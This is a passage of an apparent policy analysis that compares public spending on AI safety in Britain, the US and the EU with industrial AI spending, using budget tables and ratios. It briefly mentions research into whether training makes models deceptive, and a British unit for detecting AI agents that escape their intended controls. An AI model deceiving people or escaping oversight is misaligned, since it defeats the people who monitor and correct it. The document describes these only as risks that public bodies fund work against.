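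Testers often have little time, too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to assess some new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. An institute can partly make up for a short testing period by assigning more people, so it needs enough staff for its busiest weeks. If five developers released models in the same six weeks and each needed ten testers, the institute would need 50, nearly twice as many as CAISI's appropriation pays for.

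The cost of each test is also rising. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that the testing company Artificial Analysis spent $109 running seven standard tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and $2,767 running them on OpenAI's o1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Those sums are trivial for a government, but a 25-fold increase would matter for longer tests. Staff would still be the larger expense for many of those.

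The reply is weakest for research on why models become dangerous. To learn whether a training method makes models deceptive, researchers have to train models with and without it, and small models may not behave like large ones. Unlike developers, an institute cannot run such experiments at full scale. One per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 would have cost $50 million, more than 60% of AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 and five times CAISI's.

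## Public safety work outside the institutes' budgets

Weapons laboratories, research funders and cybersecurity agencies also do public work on AI risks, and a comparison that counts only safety institutes' budgets leaves out their spending. The omission matters most in the US, where CAISI gets less than a fifth of its own agency's AI money. But including all the other spending can easily overstate public safety spending, because much of it addresses problems that AI only partly causes, and some of the support comes from companies.

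### The rest of NIST's AI money

For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at NIST. CAISI could receive up to $10 million of that, leaving at least $45 million for other work. Actual spending may be lower, because NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI money in 2025, and the same proportion of $55 million would be about $41 million.

Americans for Responsible Innovation describes NIST's AI work as measuring what AI systems can do and where they fail, and developing test methods and technical standards. NIST's best-known AI product is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that companies use to find, measure and reduce the risks of their systems. NIST has also published a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, such as corrupting the training data, and the known defences against them.

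A hospital that uses the framework to check a diagnostic tool is making AI safer, but it isn't doing what a safety institute does. However, CAISI's tests depend on sound measurement methods, some of which NIST's other staff develop. There is no official breakdown of the $45 million by subject. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress required agencies to submit spending plans within 45 days of the law, so NIST's plan was due by about 9 March 2026, but agencies often do not publish these plans.

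### Testing and research at other American agencies

The Energy Department's laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so their staff can check whether a model reveals weapons secrets, which a company's own testers are not allowed to know. The department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, and it was right about 96% of the time in early tests.

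Safety work by experts from other agencies costs little compared with a laboratory's budget, but the amount is hard to estimate because the experts also have other jobs. In November 2024 the US institute set up a task force on national security testing with members from several departments and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. The members' salaries stayed in their home agencies' budgets.

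DARPA, which funds experimental research for the US military, has paid for work on AI reliability for years. Its GARD program developed defences against inputs that trick a model, such as subtly altered images. A later program, SABER, set out to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA also offered $29.5 million in prizes between 2023 and 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, though that contest did not test whether AI itself was dangerous.

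In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a $20 million grant program on the safety of systems that learn from data, partly funded by the private foundation Open Philanthropy. The first round of grants totaled $10.9 million. The same year, NSF and NIST jointly funded a $20 million university institute on trustworthy AI. Adding up the two agencies' programs could count that institute twice.

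### British research outside AISI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder modelled on DARPA, launched its Safeguarded AI program in 2024 with £59 million. The program aims to prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen, whereas AISI tests models to find failures. Researchers first build a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI system then proposes a plan with a proof that it avoids those outcomes, and a simpler program checks the proof. Critics mainly object that the guarantee is only as reliable as the mathematical model, while supporters reply that testing can never cover every case.

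If ARIA spread the £59 million over four years, it would spend about £15 million a year, a quarter of AISI's planned budget. ARIA's whole budget would overstate its spending on AI safety, because most of it pays for unrelated research. DSIT planned £220 million for the agency in 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30.

Research council grants are harder to count. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, and Greenberg reported in the technology news site Digit that the rest of its budget contains further AI money. Neither amount includes a separate figure for safety. One identifiable program, Responsible AI UK, began in 2023 with £31 million, but its projects cover health care, policing and other subjects as well as the safety of advanced models.

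AISI's budget already includes some grants to outside researchers. Its £5 million Challenge Fund gives them up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. A university that wins a grant may list it as research income, so adding the university's income to AISI's budget would count the grant twice.

Official spending tables don't always show safety work separately. DSIT's spending plans for 2026/27 list ARIA separately but not AISI, whose £60 million is probably part of the £1.2 billion of capital labelled "other costs". Industrial programs can also include safety work. The government's Sovereign AI Unit is running a £100 million competition for British companies, which includes a challenge to test the security of AI agents.

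### Britain's biosecurity and cyber money of October 2026

The British government announced £359 million for biosecurity and cyber defence around its October 2026 Budget, three times the £120 million it added to AISI's funding. The first four items below come from HM Treasury, and the last two from Koopman's report on Budget day.

| Item | Sum, announced | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Detecting biological threats and speeding up work on vaccines and treatments |
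| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | Surveillance, and medicines against priority pathogens |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence with AI agents, including a £25 million fund for British companies |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting AI agents that escape their intended controls, and responding to incidents |
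| Public-service cyber security | £24 million | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |

Only the National Agentic Security Unit, which gets 11% of the money, deals mainly with dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves. The unit was not in the package the Treasury announced four days before the Budget, so it is not counted in the two-thirds share for security that EconoTimes calculated from that package.

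The biosecurity laboratory will mostly use AI as a tool. It will start by improving the detection of new threats and the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Both would also help against a natural epidemic, but there is still a reasonable case for calling this safety spending. If a model that anyone can download helps someone make a pathogen, the government cannot recall the model, and early detection and vaccines may be the best protection left.

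The £25 million for British companies in the National Cyber Shield could count as industrial support just as well as public safety spending. Narayan, the AI minister, told the BBC that AI had uncovered 500 previously unknown flaws in public bodies' systems, Stan reported. The flaws were programmers' mistakes, but AI made them easier to find and so more urgent to fix.

The government has not said which years most of this money covers, so any yearly figure is an assumption. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) noted that the laboratory also had no director, site or start date yet.

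### Grants, contracts and national authorities in the EU

The AI Office pays outside contractors for some of its testing. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks from general-purpose models, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the contracts last three years, they add about €3 million a year to the roughly €6 million that the office's safety unit probably spends on staff. Some of the contract money may already be counted in the AI Office's €46.5 million set-up budget, since both come from the Digital Europe Programme.

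Horizon Europe, the EU's research program, funds a network of universities and laboratories that study secure and safe AI. The Commission and national governments have also put more than €220 million into facilities where companies can test AI products for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. These tests find faults before products reach customers, but the facilities mainly exist to help companies sell AI, so most of that money should be counted as industrial spending.

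National authorities may cost more than all of this. The AI Act requires each of the 27 member states to have at least one authority that checks AI products on the market and one that oversees the organisations certifying them. If each country employed ten people for this work at €100,000 each a year, the total would be €27 million, more than the €21 million estimated for the staff of the whole AI Office. Governments must also report their authorities' funding and staffing to the Commission every two years, which could eventually provide an actual figure. Most of these officials will deal with products such as hiring software and medical devices, not with frontier models.

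Adding the outside contracts and the national authorities to the AI Office would raise the yearly cost from €21 million to €51 million. The ratio of the EU's gigafactory money to that cost would fall from 24:1 to about 10:1. But a comparison that includes national authorities should also include national money for gigafactories. If governments only matched the EU's €500 million a year, the ratio would rise to about 20:1.

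### Support that is not cash

The Cabinet Office presents the British biosecurity laboratory as backed by "up to £300mn". Up to £200 million of that is in-kind support promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is paying. OpenAI promised £100 million of computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million of model credits, model access and technical support.

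The same £200 million could be worth very different amounts:

- £200 million is the companies' own valuation, and the "up to" means that the laboratory may receive less.
- If it costs the companies 40p to provide £1 of credits, they are giving up £80 million.
- If the laboratory would otherwise have spent £30 million on these models, the gift saves it £30 million. It cannot use credits to pay biologists.
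- The government pays nothing, so the cost in public money is zero.

The second and third figures rest on invented assumptions. Only the fourth, which does not, belongs in a comparison of public budgets. Credits may still be very useful to a laboratory that plans to run AI models constantly, but they also make it dependent on two companies whose products may contribute to the risks it studies. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research have offered help without putting a price on it, so their help adds nothing to the headline total.

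Nvidia made a similar offer earlier that month, pledging $50 million of computing a year for five years to British academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that British cloud companies will supply the capacity and that researchers will not receive grants. At Reuters' rate of $1 to £0.7472 on 24 October 2026, the pledge is worth about £37 million a year, more than 60% of AISI's planned budget.

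The state pays for public computing time, but the industrial total usually already includes that money, as with AISI's priority access to British supercomputers. In the US, Congress provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Safety researchers can apply, but so can researchers in other fields, such as farming and astronomy. Counting a safety project's computing time as safety spending is fair only if the same amount is subtracted from the compute program.

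Seconded staff raise the same problem. If a ministry lends an institute ten people and keeps paying them, their salaries are public safety spending, but the sum of the two organisations' budgets already includes them. It is better to count the hours they work on safety and leave out the ministry's budget.

Model access may be the most valuable form of support, but it has no market price. A tester who can examine an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off may learn things that no amount of computing would reveal. Any price put on this access would be falsely precise, so a budget comparison can mention it separately.

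### A narrow and a broad total

The totals below count only public cash for one year. The US figures are for fiscal 2026. The UK figures are yearly averages for 2026/27 to 2029/30, assuming that the October money is new and that the government spreads it evenly over those four years.

The narrow total includes the safety institute and other work that mainly tests advanced AI or tries to make it controllable. The broad total adds protection against harm that AI makes worse, general work on AI measurement and standards, and research council grants.

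| | UK, a year | US, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | £90 million | $10 million |
| Added for the narrow total | Safeguarded AI, £15 million; National Agentic Security Unit, £10 million | Energy Department testing, and DARPA and National Science Foundation safety research, $20 million (assumed) |
| **Narrow total** | **£115 million** | **$30 million** |
| Added for the broad total | Biosecurity, £41 million; cyber defence, £39 million; research council grants, £20 million (assumed) | The rest of NIST's AI money, $45 million |
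| **Broad total** | **£215 million** | **$75 million** |

Both assumptions are guesses. The British assumption is that 5% of UKRI's AI money goes to safety. The American assumption is a sum that would pay for about 30 testers at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, plus grants about as large as the National Science Foundation's first round in 2023.

The UK industrial figure is £492 million a year, which includes the October money for industry, skills and jobs and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, excluding AISI. The American figure is $1.03 billion, which includes the $30 million for public computing time and one-fifth of the CHIPS Act manufacturing money for 2026, a rough estimate of AI's share.

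| Safety spending counted | UK ratio | US ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Institute only | 5.5 to 1 | 103 to 1 |
| Narrow total | 4.3 to 1 | 34 to 1 |
| Broad total | 2.3 to 1 | 14 to 1 |

The American ratio changes much more because CAISI is so small that almost any other program is large beside it. It also depends more on guesswork. If the assumed $20 million were $10 million, the narrow ratio would be about 52 to 1, and if it were $40 million, about 21 to 1. The British ratios are steadier. Spreading the October money over three years from April 2027 would give yearly averages of 5.1, 4.0 and 2.0 to 1.

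A broad safety total needs a similarly broad industrial total, because broadening only the safety side can make almost any government look cautious. Adding UKRI's other AI spending to the British industrial figure would raise the broad ratio from 2.3:1 to between 2.6:1 and 4.1:1, depending on how much of that spending is already in the Action Plan. In the US, counting all $5 billion of the CHIPS manufacturing money for 2026, instead of one-fifth, would raise the ratio from 14:1 to 67:1.

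The table counts public computing time as industrial in both countries. Moving the American $30 million to the safety side would lower the broad ratio from 14 to 1 to about 10 to 1. In Britain, adding the company credits and Nvidia's computing at face value would raise the broad total by 40%, from £215 million to about £302 million a year, without any more public money.

The wider totals also shrink the gap between the two countries. At the exchange rate of 24 October 2026, AISI's £90 million is about 12 times CAISI's budget, but Britain's narrow total is only about five times the American one. Britain's broad total is 3.8 times the American one, but this overstates the gap because the American figure excludes biosecurity and cyber defence, on which the US government spends billions of dollars. Removing those items from the British total reduces the ratio to 2.4.

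### Institute money that pays for other work

Institutes also spend some of their own money on work that has little to do with safety, which makes the gap with industrial programs look smaller than it is. In 2025, for example, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It tested how easily attackers could take control of AI agents built on the models, which is safety work. It also compared the models' cost and performance with those of American models, which mainly helps officials and companies follow the competition.

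Standards work is just as mixed. A standard for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is safety work, while one that lets different companies' agents exchange data is mostly commercial. If half of CAISI's $10 million went to commercial work, the institute-only ratio would double to 206:1, and the narrow ratio would rise from 34:1 to 41:1.

The correction for AISI is probably much smaller, because its mandate is narrower. Removing a tenth of its £90 million would change the institute-only ratio from 5.5:1 to 6.1:1. Grants from AISI's Challenge Fund are safety spending because they go to research on misuse, human oversight and the protection of critical systems, even though ministers often describe AISI's work as a way to encourage adoption and said the same of the fund.

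Four of the six units in the EU's AI Office promote or apply AI. Counting only the safety unit's staff raises the gigafactory ratio from 24:1 to 83:1, a larger effect than including the missing money from outside the office would have. An institute could settle most of these questions by publishing the staff hours and outside spending for each of its tasks.
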